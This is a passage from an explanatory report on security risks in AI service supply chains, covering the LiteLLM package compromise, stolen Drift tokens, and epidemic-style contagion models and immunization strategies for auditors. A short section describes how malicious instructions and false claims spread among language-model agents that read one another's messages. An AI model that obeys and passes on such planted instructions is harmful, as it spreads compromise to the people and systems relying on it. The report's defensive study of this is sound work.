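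Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM's maintainers say that PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, which would be about 11:19. Integrity360 reports that researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The later quarantine time fits the reported discovery better. LiteLLM's maintainers themselves told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

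The difference matters because developers and automated systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At an even rate of 3 million a day, there would be about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 370,000 in three hours. These are not victim counts, because one automated system may download the package hundreds of times and many requests are for older versions. Nobody has published a reliable count of the applications that lost secrets.

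An application's exposure depended on how it chose its LiteLLM version. If the bank's system had rebuilt its loan tool at 11:00 that morning and requested the newest version, it would have installed the malicious code. The same rebuild would have been harmless if the bank's developers had *pinned* LiteLLM, that is, specified an exact earlier version. LiteLLM's official ready-made package for running the gateway was safe for this reason. Some developers may not have known that they needed to pin LiteLLM, because another package they used installed it for them.

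Pinning protects an application against a bad release, but an application that never updates keeps its old flaws. Gu and colleagues found 139,475 applications, about 14% of their sample, running outdated toolkits with known flaws that could let an attacker run code. Pinning can lengthen *patch latency*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and the deployment of its fix.

Luck also helped to end the LiteLLM attack. According to Trend Micro, a bug in the malware made it copy itself endlessly, which crashed the machines it ran on. Without the bug, the malware might have kept stealing secrets unnoticed. Even after PyPI removed the packages, any stolen password still worked until its owner changed it.

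### Stolen credentials

Some services hold keys to their customers' other systems. An attacker who steals those keys can access each customer's system as if they were the service, without finding a flaw in that system. How far the attacker gets depends on what each key permits and how soon someone revokes it.

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connect it to other software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift holds a *token* for each connection, a digital key that lets it in without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The tokens worked without the chat agent's model, so the attackers did not need to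 trick it. The theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform either.

Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days after publishing its findings, Google reported that on 9 August the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially stolen. The email attack could reach only accounts that had been connected to Drift, so a company that had granted fewer connections had less data at risk.

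The thieves also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud service keys, which can let a theft from a shared service spread to other systems. If a sales employee has pasted a cloud password into a customer record, a thief who reads the record can enter a system that never had any connection to Drift. Larsen and colleagues concluded that collecting such credentials was the attackers' main aim, but they did not document any later break-ins.

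A platform can also expose credentials through its own design. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that may have leaked secrets even though their developers had followed the official instructions for handling them, because the platforms let anyone read the applications' activity logs. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many leaks. A platform could fix this for all its applications by making the logs private.

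### Losses beyond the direct customers

Research on AI services has not yet measured what such incidents cost the wider economy. The best evidence comes from attacks on older software and technology suppliers. In June 2017, attackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself through the networks of large international firms. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, compared customers of those firms with similar companies that did not buy from them. The customers' profits fell even though NotPetya had not infected them, because their suppliers could not deliver. Together, the customers lost about four times as much as the firms that the malware hit directly. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

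In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, Kotidis and Schreft (2022) studied a multi-day attack on a company that supplied technology to banks. Banks that used the supplier had trouble sending payments, so banks that had never used it received less money than they expected. Those banks drew on their reserves or borrowed, which let them keep paying others and stopped the problem from spreading further.

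Both studies found losses at firms that a count of the supplier's dependents would leave out. If the bank's loan tool fails, a builder waiting for a loan may miss a payment to a timber merchant, and neither appears in the dependency graph. But the factor of four may not apply to AI services. NotPetya stopped ports and factories for days or weeks, while the outages of 3 September lasted a few hours and mostly interrupted work that people could postpone.

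### Common causes, onward spread and missing incidents

Of these incidents, the LiteLLM attack is the clearest example of both mechanisms. The attackers reached LiteLLM through contagion, using one compromised tool to enter the next. Everyone who then installed the malicious versions suffered a common-cause failure.

| Incident | Known reach | Time to containment | Common cause? | Onward spread? |
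|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | 12 days for most tokens | Yes | Attempted, not documented |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No reliable count | 40 minutes to 3 hours to quarantine | Yes | Yes, from Trivy to LiteLLM |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal data and credentials | About 4 days | No harm to hosted applications found | Four accounts at other services |
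| Outages, 3 September 2026 | Customers of three providers | 34 minutes to 3.5 hours | Yes within each provider, unproven across them | None reported |

The backdoored applications that Gu and colleagues found also fit the definition of contagion, although a developer had to copy them at each step. Mathematical models of contagion usually assume that a compromise spreads by itself, which was true of NotPetya but of few of the AI incidents here.

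The pass-through rate also depends on the route. A clerk who checks the loan tool's figures may catch a manipulated answer but cannot restore a model that has gone down. Pinning would have kept the malicious LiteLLM versions out of the bank's tool but would not have protected a token the bank had given to Drift. An auditor who measures one pass-through rate for an application and uses it for every kind of flaw could be badly wrong.

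The attacks and faults in the table's four incidents involved servers, software releases and credentials, not manipulation of a customer's model. This is a reason to devote part of a service's audit to its hosting and keys. But the incidents are weak evidence of how often each kind of flaw occurs, because a prompt injection that exposes one patient's record may never become public.

Publicised incidents also overrepresent large providers, which have public status pages, millions of users who complain and reporters who follow them. Suppose large providers have 20 incidents in a year and small ones have 400. If 90% of the incidents at large providers become public and 2% of those at small ones do, the public record will contain 18 incidents from large providers and 8 from small ones. Large providers will then account for 69% of publicised incidents but less than 5% of all incidents. Cen and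 colleagues' map of the industry has the same bias towards large providers.

If every incident harms all the dependents equally, the large providers' incidents harm 20,000 applications and the small providers' harm 4,000, so the small providers would still not be the better place to test. But an auditor who used press reports to estimate how often services fail would badly underestimate the risk at a small supplier, such as a transcription service that only a few hospitals use.

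## What contagion models predict

Researchers use mathematical models, mostly from epidemiology, to estimate how far a compromise could spread. The basic results are theorems and approximations about abstract networks. The models built for AI vendors and company networks use invented data.

### Compromise with and without immunity

In the *SIS model* (susceptible, infected, susceptible), every node is either vulnerable or compromised. A compromised node compromises each vulnerable neighbour at a rate β and recovers at a rate μ. An attacker can then compromise it again, as when a company restores a hacked server from a backup without fixing the flaw that let the attacker in, so an outbreak can go on indefinitely. In the *SIR model* (susceptible, infected, recovered), a node that recovers is immune, as a server is to a particular flaw after a patch, so an outbreak always ends.

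The ratio λ = β/μ matters most. If a compromised service compromises any given application at a rate of β = 0.04 per day and takes an average of 1/μ = 5 days to recover, then λ = 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. Patch latency is part of the recovery time, so faster patching lowers λ.

### Deriving the threshold

Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, review the standard derivation for the SIS model. Let x_i be the probability that node i is compromised, and let a_ij be 1 if node j can compromise node i directly and 0 if it cannot. With time measured in average recovery periods, the probability changes at the rate

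dx_i/dt = −x_i + λ(1 − x_i) Σ_j a_ij x_j

The first term is recovery. The second is the probability that node i is still vulnerable, multiplied by the infection pressure from its compromised neighbours. At the start of an outbreak every x_i is small, so the factor 1 − x_i is close to 1 and can be omitted.

The numbers a_ij form the network's matrix, A. Multiplying a list of node values by A replaces each node's value with the sum of the values at the nodes that can compromise it. For some lists, this multiplies every value by the same number, which is an *eigenvalue* of A. For the list that goes with the largest eigenvalue, Λ, the equation becomes dx/dt = (λΛ − 1)x, so the compromise grows if λ is above 1/Λ, the approximate *epidemic threshold*, and shrinks if λ is below it.

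The threshold 1/Λ is approximate because the derivation treats neighbours as independent. A compromised node's neighbours are more likely than other nodes to be compromised already, which wastes some of the attacker's attempts. The true threshold can therefore be higher than 1/Λ but never lower. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) extends this bound to the SIR model and to networks with one-way links.

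The bound is useful to a cautious auditor because it guarantees that an outbreak will die out quickly when λ is below 1/Λ. In a network of N nodes, the outbreak's expected duration is then at most (ln N + 1)/(1 − λΛ) average recovery periods. When λ is above 1/Λ, the bound doesn't establish whether an outbreak will die out quickly or persist.

### A hub with 100 two-way links

Suppose 100 applications depend on one service, and a compromise can travel along each link in both directions. Give the service the value s and each application the value a. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix changes the service's value to 100a and each application's value to s. If Λ is an eigenvalue, then 100a = Λs and s = Λa, so Λ² = 100. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 10, and the threshold is 1/Λ = 0.1.

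Tracing a compromise from a service to its applications and back gives the same number. With λ = 0.1, a compromised service compromises about 100 × 0.1 = 10 applications before it recovers. Each of those applications has about a 0.1 chance of compromising the service again, so together they compromise it about once, which is just enough to sustain the outbreak.

*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) also gives formulas for how much of such a star is compromised above the threshold. With λ = 0.2, the service is compromised about 71% of the time and each application 12.5% of the time. With λ = 0.05, half the threshold, an outbreak's expected duration is at most 11.2 recovery periods, or about eight weeks if recovery takes five days.

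Immunity greatly changes the outcome. In the SIR model with λ = 0.2, a compromised service passes the compromise to each of the 100 applications with probability λ/(1 + λ) = 1/6, so about 17 are compromised. The outbreak then ends because the service cannot be compromised again. If the attacker starts at one application instead, the expected number of other applications harmed is 1/6 × 99 × 1/6 = 2.75.

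1/Λ can be far too pessimistic a threshold for flaws that a patch removes for good, because a hub that can be compromised only once cannot sustain an outbreak. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated SIR outbreaks on random networks of different sizes for which 1/Λ was between about 0.06 and 0.11, and their results fitted a threshold of about 0.31 much better. Temporary immunity also shortens outbreaks. Lam, Nguyen and Yang (2024), in *Optimal bound for survival time of the SIRS process on star graphs*, proved that when nodes become vulnerable again after a period of immunity, the survival time on a star with n applications grows only as a power of λ²n. The result holds even if only the hub gains immunity. By contrast, SIS outbreaks above the threshold typically last for a time that grows exponentially with some power of the network's size.

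### One-way arrows

So far the links have run both ways, but the arrows in a dependency graph run one way. If a compromise can travel only along those arrows, the applications in the star cannot infect the service. The conditions become 0 = Λs and s = Λa, and the only solution is Λ = 0, so no spreading rate can sustain the outbreak. The same is true of longer chains without loops, such as a cloud host that supplies a model service, which in turn supplies a vendor with 400 shops.

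With an eigenvalue of zero and λ = 4, a compromised service would still reach an average of 80 of its 100 applications before it recovered. The applications could not pass the compromise back, so fixing the service and then each application would eliminate it. This is the common-cause failure described in earlier sections, and the epidemic threshold does not determine how much harm it does.

Drysdale and Johnson (2024), in *The Connection between Non-normality and Trophic Coherence in Directed Graphs*, simulated a simple SIS process on directed networks that ranged from neatly layered to tangled. They measured layering with the same spring model as SpringRank. The strain left in the springs is 0 if every link spans exactly one level, as in the one-way star, and 1 if every node's incoming and outgoing links balance, as in the two-way star. In the neatly layered networks, an outbreak could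 surge at first but then died out. Outbreaks persisted only where a group of nodes could all reach one another.

Contagion therefore needs return paths, through which a compromised application can compromise the service, and an auditor can count these separately from dependents. If only four of the 100 applications have a return path, the eigenvalue is √4 = 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the service has 10,000 applications and the same four return paths, the eigenvalue is still 2. The extra dependents increase the harm from each compromise of the service, but they don't make the outbreak more likely to sustain itself.

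In large random networks where all links run both ways, the epidemic threshold falls towards zero as the largest hub grows. Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, found that with one-way links the threshold is 1 divided by the average number of links per node, with or without hubs. They assumed that nodes with many outgoing links are no more likely than others to have many incoming ones. A service that both serves thousands of agents and receives data from them would break that assumption and be more dangerous than their result suggests.

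### Where return paths come from

Stolen credentials can reverse the direction in which an attack spreads. An attacker who finds a provider's password in a customer's files can move from the customer to the provider, and a worm can use one developer's credentials to publish the next malicious package. Attacks can also spread in both directions between agents that read one another's messages.

For agents, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of language-model trading systems, replaces the eigenvalue with a simpler rule. A malicious instruction tends to spread if the number of agents that read each message, multiplied by the probability that a reader both obeys the instruction and passes it on, is above 1. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the product exceeds 1 with more than ten agents, even for the most resistant model tested. This implies that about one exposure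 in ten succeeded for that model. The rule applies only to the early phase, before the attack runs out of new agents.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, connected six copies of grok-4.3, introduced a false claim at one of them and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it, over 36 tasks. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim when each agent had two links, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim in each case, so the number of adopters rose in proportion to the number of links.

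On 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. Even with five links per agent, only a third of the other agents ended up accepting it, because everyone had already heard it in the first round. The experiment used a factual error in a very small group, so its results provide little evidence about attacks on large systems. They do support the idea that more links lead to more spread when each link carries the same risk.

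That condition may not hold for every attack. Niu and colleagues prove that if each compromised node has a fixed total capacity to spread and divides it among its links, the threshold does not depend on the number of links. In the star of 100 applications, the compromise would then sustain itself only if each compromised node could compromise at least one other, whereas 0.1 per link was enough before. A malicious software update takes the attacker no more effort with 10,000 customers than with 100, so the ordinary threshold fits it better. An intruder who works through customers' accounts by hand is closer to the fixed-capacity case.

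In either version, the risk of a large outbreak also rises gradually across the threshold. In Niu and colleagues' simulations of 32 agents, large outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each error caused an average of 0.64 new ones, and in 19.6% of runs when the average was 1.2, well past the threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers networks with two kinds of node. Suppose each compromised service compromises b applications and a other services, and each compromised application compromises c services and d other applications. If a and d are both below 1, the compromise sustains itself when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). The star at its threshold has b = 10, c = 0.1 and a = d = 0, so both sides equal 1. If each compromised application also compromised half an application on average through shared data (d = 0.5), c = 0.05 would be enough to reach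 the threshold. If applications cannot compromise services (c = 0), there is no loop between the two, however many customers the service has.

It would not protect those customers from a flaw in the service itself. Nagaraj and Lee prove that dividing a fleet of agents into segments can change the conditions for contagion but leaves a minimum level of extreme loss that comes from the shared model. Only preventing the model's failure or ending the agents' common reliance on it lowers that minimum.

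### A simulated attack on banks' AI vendors

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, applied an SIR model to almost exactly the auditor's setting. Leytes, who works at the financial-software company NICE Actimize, generated 60 AI vendors and 220 banks with 2,476 service links between them and 1,400 loans between banks. The typical vendor serves 32 banks and the largest serves 194. The simulation runs for 25 to 30 days under these rules:

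- A compromised vendor compromises every other vendor that shares a bank with it, with probability 0.10 per step for each. It recovers with probability 0.18 per step and is then immune.
- A compromised vendor can impair the banks it serves. The chance is higher if the bank relies heavily on that vendor and on AI in general. Each hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to the bank's impairment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
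- A bank whose impairment reaches 0.4 passes losses to the banks that are exposed to it. A bank defaults when its incoming losses exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

| Starting point | Impaired banks at the peak | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| One top vendor | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One mid-tier vendor | 71 | $194 billion |
| One low-tier vendor | 12 | $0 |
| Ten random low-tier vendors | About 27 | Nearly $0 |
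| Two top vendors | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One top vendor, patch latency doubled | 152 | $2,342 billion |
| One top vendor, more loans between banks | 141 | $2,113 billion |

Leytes concludes that the concentration of vendors, not their number, drives the worst losses. Leytes also makes clear that the dollar figures are not forecasts, because no real bank or vendor supplied data.

The top vendor serves 194 banks directly, more than the 128 that were impaired, so its result can be explained without contagion between vendors. Contagion probably matters more for a mid-tier vendor. The median vendor serves 32 banks, but a mid-tier compromise impaired 71 and involved 22 vendors at its peak.

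The rule that spreads the compromise among vendors is also the least realistic one. It lets one vendor compromise another merely because they share a customer, even if that bank is unharmed and keeps their systems completely separate. The average vendor shares a bank with 41 of the other 59. If all 41 were still vulnerable, it would compromise about 0.10 × 41/0.18 = 22.8 others, far above the one needed for an outbreak. Leytes acknowledges that real movement between vendors would depend on shared code and identity systems. An auditor would have to look for these return paths, and most pairs of vendors with a common customer may have none.

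The result for the ten small vendors is hard to reconcile with these rules. Since the top vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks, nearly any small vendor will share a bank with it. At each step, a compromised small vendor has a 10% chance of compromising the top vendor and an 18% chance of recovering, so it succeeds before it recovers with probability 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.82) = 0.38. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.62¹⁰, or about 99%. Almost every run should then become a top-vendor outbreak, with far more than 27 impaired banks. Perhaps the code, which Leytes has released, applies a rule that the paper omits. Until someone checks, the comparison is weak support for the conclusion about concentration. (Leytes also describes 27 as an order of magnitude below 128, when it is about a fifth.)

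### What faster patching does in the simulation

Leytes varied patch latency from a quarter to three times its normal value. The number of impaired banks and the worst losses reportedly rise more and more steeply as latency increases. Leytes recommends that supervisors set firm limits on patching times.

The published figures suggest a smaller benefit from fast patching than this implies. Doubling the latency raised the number of impaired banks from 128 to 152, or by 19%. A straight line through those two points gives 128 − 0.75 × 24 = 110 impaired banks at a quarter of the normal latency. If the curve bends upward throughout this range, it lies above that line at shorter latencies, so patching four times as fast spares at most 18 banks.

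Faster recovery would plausibly bring only a small benefit in this model, because even if vendors recovered four times as fast, each compromised vendor could compromise 5.7 others, far above the outbreak threshold. With a more realistic rule for spread between vendors, the same improvement might stop the outbreak entirely.

The increase of 24 banks may be partly an artefact. Under the written rules, loans between banks cause defaults but not impairment, yet adding loans raised the number of impaired banks by 13. Chance or another unstated rule must explain that difference, and either could also affect the patch-latency result.

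Leytes's simulation also has no fallback arrangements. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025), the published version of a study of a real attack on a technology supplier, found that continuity plans at the banks and the supplier cut the direct effect on payments by more than half, and that large banks coped better than small ones. Leytes instead gives the largest banks the heaviest dependence on AI, which makes them easier to impair, and no compensating advantage. But the real attack took an older kind of service offline, and a backup way to send payments would help less against an AI service that kept running and gave wrong answers.

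### Ranking the vendors

An auditor might care more about which vendor to test first than about the size of a simulated crisis. Leytes compared three ways to rank vendors by how likely they are to cause a cascade of bank failures. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen vendor that caused a cascade above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis for the ranking | AUROC |
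|---|---|
| Links to the largest banks | 0.744 |
| Banks impaired when the simulation starts at that vendor | 0.786 |
| A trained model using vendor traits, past incidents and links | 0.817 |

These results depend on how Leytes decided which vendors had caused a cascade, and the paper describes this in two ways. In one passage, the answer comes from a separate run of the simulation. In another, Leytes draws it at random for each incident, with log-odds of

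−2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045 × criticality + 0.021 × patch latency in days

The trained model receives information about all three quantities, along with each vendor's past rate of cascades. If Leytes used the formula, at least part of the model's score comes from relearning it. The ranking by links would also score higher, because Leytes assigned more banks to vendors that were more critical.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Removing the incident history, which includes severity, lowers the trained model's AUROC to 0.774, while removing information about links lowers it only to 0.797. But logistic regression has the same mathematical form as the formula, so it should have done well if the formula explained everything. It scored only 0.697, the worst of the five methods that Leytes trained. Averaging each vendor's incidents would blur the relationship, but probably not enough to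 put logistic regression last. Most likely, the trained model partly recovered the formula.

The differences are also small for a system with 60 vendors. If Leytes held back 20 of them for the test and seven had caused cascades, the ranking would have to order 7 × 13 = 91 pairs, each with one vendor that had caused a cascade and one that hadn't. The trained model's lead of 0.031 over the simulation would then amount to about three pairs. Leytes acknowledges that using one simulator to create both the shocks and the answers inflates the scores. None of the three figures shows how well a ranking would identify dangerous vendors outside the simulation.

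### When repairs fall behind

Finding a flaw reduces risk only after someone fixes it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) combines a model of contagion with a repair backlog for a company's systems. AI tools help find flaws faster, but each system's owners can fix only so many at a time. For example, if a team can fix 10 flaws a week and a new tool raises the number it receives from 8 to 16, the backlog grows by 6 a week. Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at deciding which flaws to fix first.

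A backlog of known but unrepaired flaws makes contagion easier. A system with B such flaws has a susceptibility of 1 − e^(−0.55B), which is 0.42 for one flaw and 0.94 for five. Faghani multiplies the strength of each incoming link by this susceptibility and derives a threshold from the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. A growing backlog raises the eigenvalue, so a network can cross the threshold without gaining any links.

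Faghani simulated 260 systems in a network with a few large hubs, with discovery at eight times its normal speed. The defences included doubling the repair capacity and *segmentation*, which here meant cutting the strength of every link by 60%. Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can reduce spread more effectively than faster repair in networks dominated by hubs, but the paper's results for such a network suggest that faster repair is more effective.

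| Defence | Mean backlog per system | Risk score | Steps until 20% compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

The risk score weights compromised systems by their importance, so a lower score is better. Faster repair lowers the score more than segmentation does, and the difference is many times the reported uncertainty of about 0.01. Combining the two lowers it only slightly more than faster repair alone. Faghani reran this comparison after revising the model, so the abstract may describe an earlier result.

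Repair does so well in the equations because it lowers each system's susceptibility. If every system had the average backlog, doubling repair capacity would cut susceptibility from 0.38 to 0.17, or by 57%. That would weaken the links almost as much as segmentation does. It would also make each system harder to compromise directly from outside, which segmentation does not. The comparison cannot show which defence a real company should buy, because Faghani does not estimate the cost of either.

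The simulation also does not test the threshold. The theorem requires compromised systems to recover, but under Faghani's rule for the simulation, the probability that a system is compromised never falls. Given enough time, any system with a steady backlog would almost certainly be compromised, even if it were isolated. A version with recovery might show a larger benefit from segmentation, since weaker links could then stop an outbreak instead of only slowing it.

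For an auditor, the most important assumption in Faghani's equations is that only known flaws in the backlog make a system easier to compromise. Because undiscovered flaws carry no risk in the model, more testing can look harmful even when attackers are likely to find the same flaws themselves. An auditor who reports 30 flaws to a provider that can fix 10 a month creates a three-month backlog. Whether the provider's customers are safer during those months depends on how well the provider keeps the list secret, whether it fixes the worst flaws first, and how soon attackers would have found the flaws anyway.

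## Protecting the most connected services first

An auditor who can count on repairs still has to decide where to look for flaws first. The standard strategy in research on network epidemics is *targeted immunization*, which means protecting the most connected nodes first. The evidence for it comes from abstract models and studies of older software, not from tests of AI services.

### Random and targeted protection

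In these models, a protected node is immune and passes nothing on, as if someone had removed it from the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, calculated how many nodes must be immune before an outbreak dies out. They used the SIS model with two-way links. If someone chooses the nodes at random, the critical fraction is

g = 1 − ⟨k⟩ / (λ⟨k²⟩)

Here λ is the ratio of the spreading rate to the recovery rate, k is a node's degree, ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. Squaring the degrees gives hubs a very large weight in ⟨k²⟩.

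Suppose 1,000 nodes have four links each and λ is 0.3. Then ⟨k⟩ = 4, ⟨k²⟩ = 16 and g = 1 − 4/(0.3 × 16), so random protection must cover about 17% of the nodes. If 990 of the nodes instead have three links and the other ten have 103, the mean degree is still 4, but ⟨k²⟩ rises to 115 and g to 88%, because random protection misses most of the hubs until it covers most of the network. Protecting only the ten hubs, 1% of the nodes, would be enough. About a quarter of the other nodes' links lead to a hub, so protecting the hubs raises the epidemic threshold from about 0.03 to 0.40, which is above λ.

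Many real networks are roughly *scale-free*, meaning the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), where γ is the degree exponent. If γ is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and g approaches 100%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out the case γ = 3 for a Barabási–Albert network, which grows one node at a time, with each new node making m links, mostly to nodes that already have many. With m = 3 and λ = 0.25, their approximations imply that random protection must cover about 71% of a network of 10,000 nodes and 81% of one with a million.

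For targeted protection in the same kind of network, the critical fraction is about

g ≈ exp(−2/(mλ))

where m is also the smallest number of links that any node has. With m = 3 and λ = 0.25, this is exp(−2.67), or 7%. At λ = 0.1 it would be only 0.1%.

In simulations with between 10,000 and a million nodes, the threshold at λ = 0.25 was about 16%, more than twice the formula's prediction. The formula omits terms that are negligible only when the cut-off degree for protection is very high. Restoring them raises the prediction to about 8%, so most of the gap must have another cause. The formula's assumption that neighbours are independent could contribute, as could the estimation of the 16% by extending a straight line from the last data points. The simulated figure is safer to plan with, and it is still far below the figures for random protection. In a network where every node had about six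 links, targeting did no better than random choice, and both needed about 38.5%.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran the model on a map of part of the Internet, with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 links. Protecting a random quarter of the nodes cut the number of compromised nodes by less than half, but protecting a very small share, starting with the most connected nodes, prevented persistent outbreaks.

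Data on real computer viruses give the theory some indirect support. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, uses records from 1996 to 2000. Viruses that survived the first two months typically lasted 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Yet they infected at most about one computer in 1,000. In a network without hubs, a virus could persist at such a low level only if its spreading rate were almost exactly at the threshold. Large hubs let a virus survive even with a low spreading rate, so its rate doesn't have to be near a threshold.

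All these thresholds assume two-way links, so an auditor can't use them to decide how many AI services to test in a dependency graph, where most links run one way. In such a graph, the benefit of securing a service is roughly proportional to its number of dependents, and the danger to the rest of the network doesn't suddenly disappear at any point.

### Finding hubs without a full map

Targeted protection requires ranking every node by degree. A less strict version, *proportional immunization*, protects a larger share of nodes at each higher degree. The minimum share for nodes with k links is 1 − 1/(λk), and nodes with fewer than 1/λ links need no protection. At λ = 0.25, the minimum is 20% of nodes with five links and 96% of those with 100. For γ = 3, the total share of nodes protected is (mλ)²/3, or 19% when m = 3. This is less efficient than targeting because some of the effort goes to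 nodes with few links, but it may require only a rough count of each node's links.

*Acquaintance immunization* does not require counting each node's links. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed choosing a node at random, then choosing one of its neighbours at random and protecting that neighbour. A node with 100 links is about 100 times as likely to be chosen this way as a node with one. For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, protecting about 25% of the nodes is enough, whereas random protection needs nearly 100%. The method does require asking many nodes to name a neighbour. At an exponent of 2.5, the number of requests is about 81% of the number of nodes, or about half that if each node asked names more than one neighbour.

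An auditor could ask ten of the 400 shops in the earlier example where they got their chatbot. All ten would name the vendor, even if none knew about the other 399 shops. They might not know which model service the vendor uses, so the auditor would have to ask the vendor.

Partial maps can also work well. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (2020) describes a method in which an auditor sees only n nodes at a time and protects the most connected of them. With n = 1 this is random protection, and as n grows the results quickly approach those of a full map. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) reports a method that uses only local information and works practically as well as the best strategy with a full map. So the gaps in existing maps of the AI industry may not matter much for finding its largest hubs, though gaps that follow a pattern, such as the small suppliers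 missing from maps based on news reports, are more serious.

### Choosing a group of nodes

Ranking nodes one at a time can produce a poor group to protect, because their descendants may overlap. In the earlier example, the cloud host, the model service and the vendor have the most descendants, but the same 400 shops make up nearly all of each total. If the vendor were immune, no upstream compromise could reach the shops. Also protecting the host and the model service would then add only those two nodes plus the hospital and the bank. An unrelated service with 50 applications would be a better second choice.

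The simplest remedy is to recount each node's links after each choice, ignoring links to nodes already immune, as *Immunization for complex network based on the effective degree of vertex* (2011) recommends. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a more effective version that recalculates betweenness after every removal. Another method immunizes the nodes that split the network into parts of about equal size, which takes far fewer immune nodes than ranking by degree.

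Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, score each node by its *collective influence*, which depends on its own links and on those of nodes a set distance away. At a distance of one step, the score is

(k_i − 1) × Σ_j (k_j − 1)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats.

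Suppose three services each have 49 applications and a link to the same gateway. Each service then has 50 links and the gateway has three. The gateway scores 2 × (49 + 49 + 49) = 294. Each service scores 49 × 2 = 98, because its applications have no other links and add nothing to the sum. The gateway ranks first, since removing it cuts the services off from one another.

Morone and Makse applied the method to a network of Twitter users and broke it into small pieces. Removing the same number of users by degree, PageRank or similar rankings still left 30% to 70% of the users connected. Those rankings needed about 50% more removals to break up the network. One reason was that many hubs were connected to each other, so removing one made the next less important.

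Other methods, such as the well-known NetShield, score the whole group by how far its removal lowers the network's largest eigenvalue, which raises the epidemic threshold. *Network node immunization* (2026), which proposes an improvement to NetShield, proves that the eigenvalue never falls by more than NetShield's score, so a high score can overstate the benefit. *Combinatorial Trace Method for Network Immunization* (2019) instead counts the round trips through the network that pass through the group, and favours nodes that are far apart. Its score has diminishing returns, so a given node adds less to a large group than to a small one. Repeatedly adding the best next node therefore gives at least 63% of the highest possible score.

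For an auditor, the overlap is smaller than these methods imply, because an audit does not make the vendor immune to upstream faults. The vendor's chatbot still calls the model after the audit, so a flaw in the model can reach the shops through the chatbot. Auditors also test the host, the model service and the vendor for three different sets of faults.

An application that relies on two services may gain more from the second audit than from the first. Suppose each service has an independent 50% chance of a serious flaw, and either flaw would harm the application. The application's risk of harm is 75%. Making one service safe lowers the risk to 50%, and making the other safe lowers it to zero. The best choice in the gateway example also depends on the goal. Protecting the gateway stops a compromise of one service from spreading to the other two, but does not protect the 49 applications that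 use the compromised service.

### Vetting the hubs of npm

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) simulated vetting the most connected packages first, using records up to April 2018 from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The dependency graph had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million dependencies. Because packages use other packages, installing an average one meant trusting about 80 others and the roughly 40 *maintainers* who could publish new versions of them. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others.

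The researchers simulated npm vetting the most influential packages first. They stopped counting vetted packages among those that developers had to trust, then recalculated the average number. They did the same for maintainers, whom npm could train, identify and require to protect their accounts properly.

| Vetted first | Share of all | Effect on the average number trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 300 packages | 0.04% | Halved |
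| 1,500 packages | 0.2% | Cut to a tenth |
| 4,000 packages | 0.6% | Cut to a twenty-fifth |
| 140 maintainers | 0.07% | Halved |
| 600 maintainers | 0.3% | Below five |

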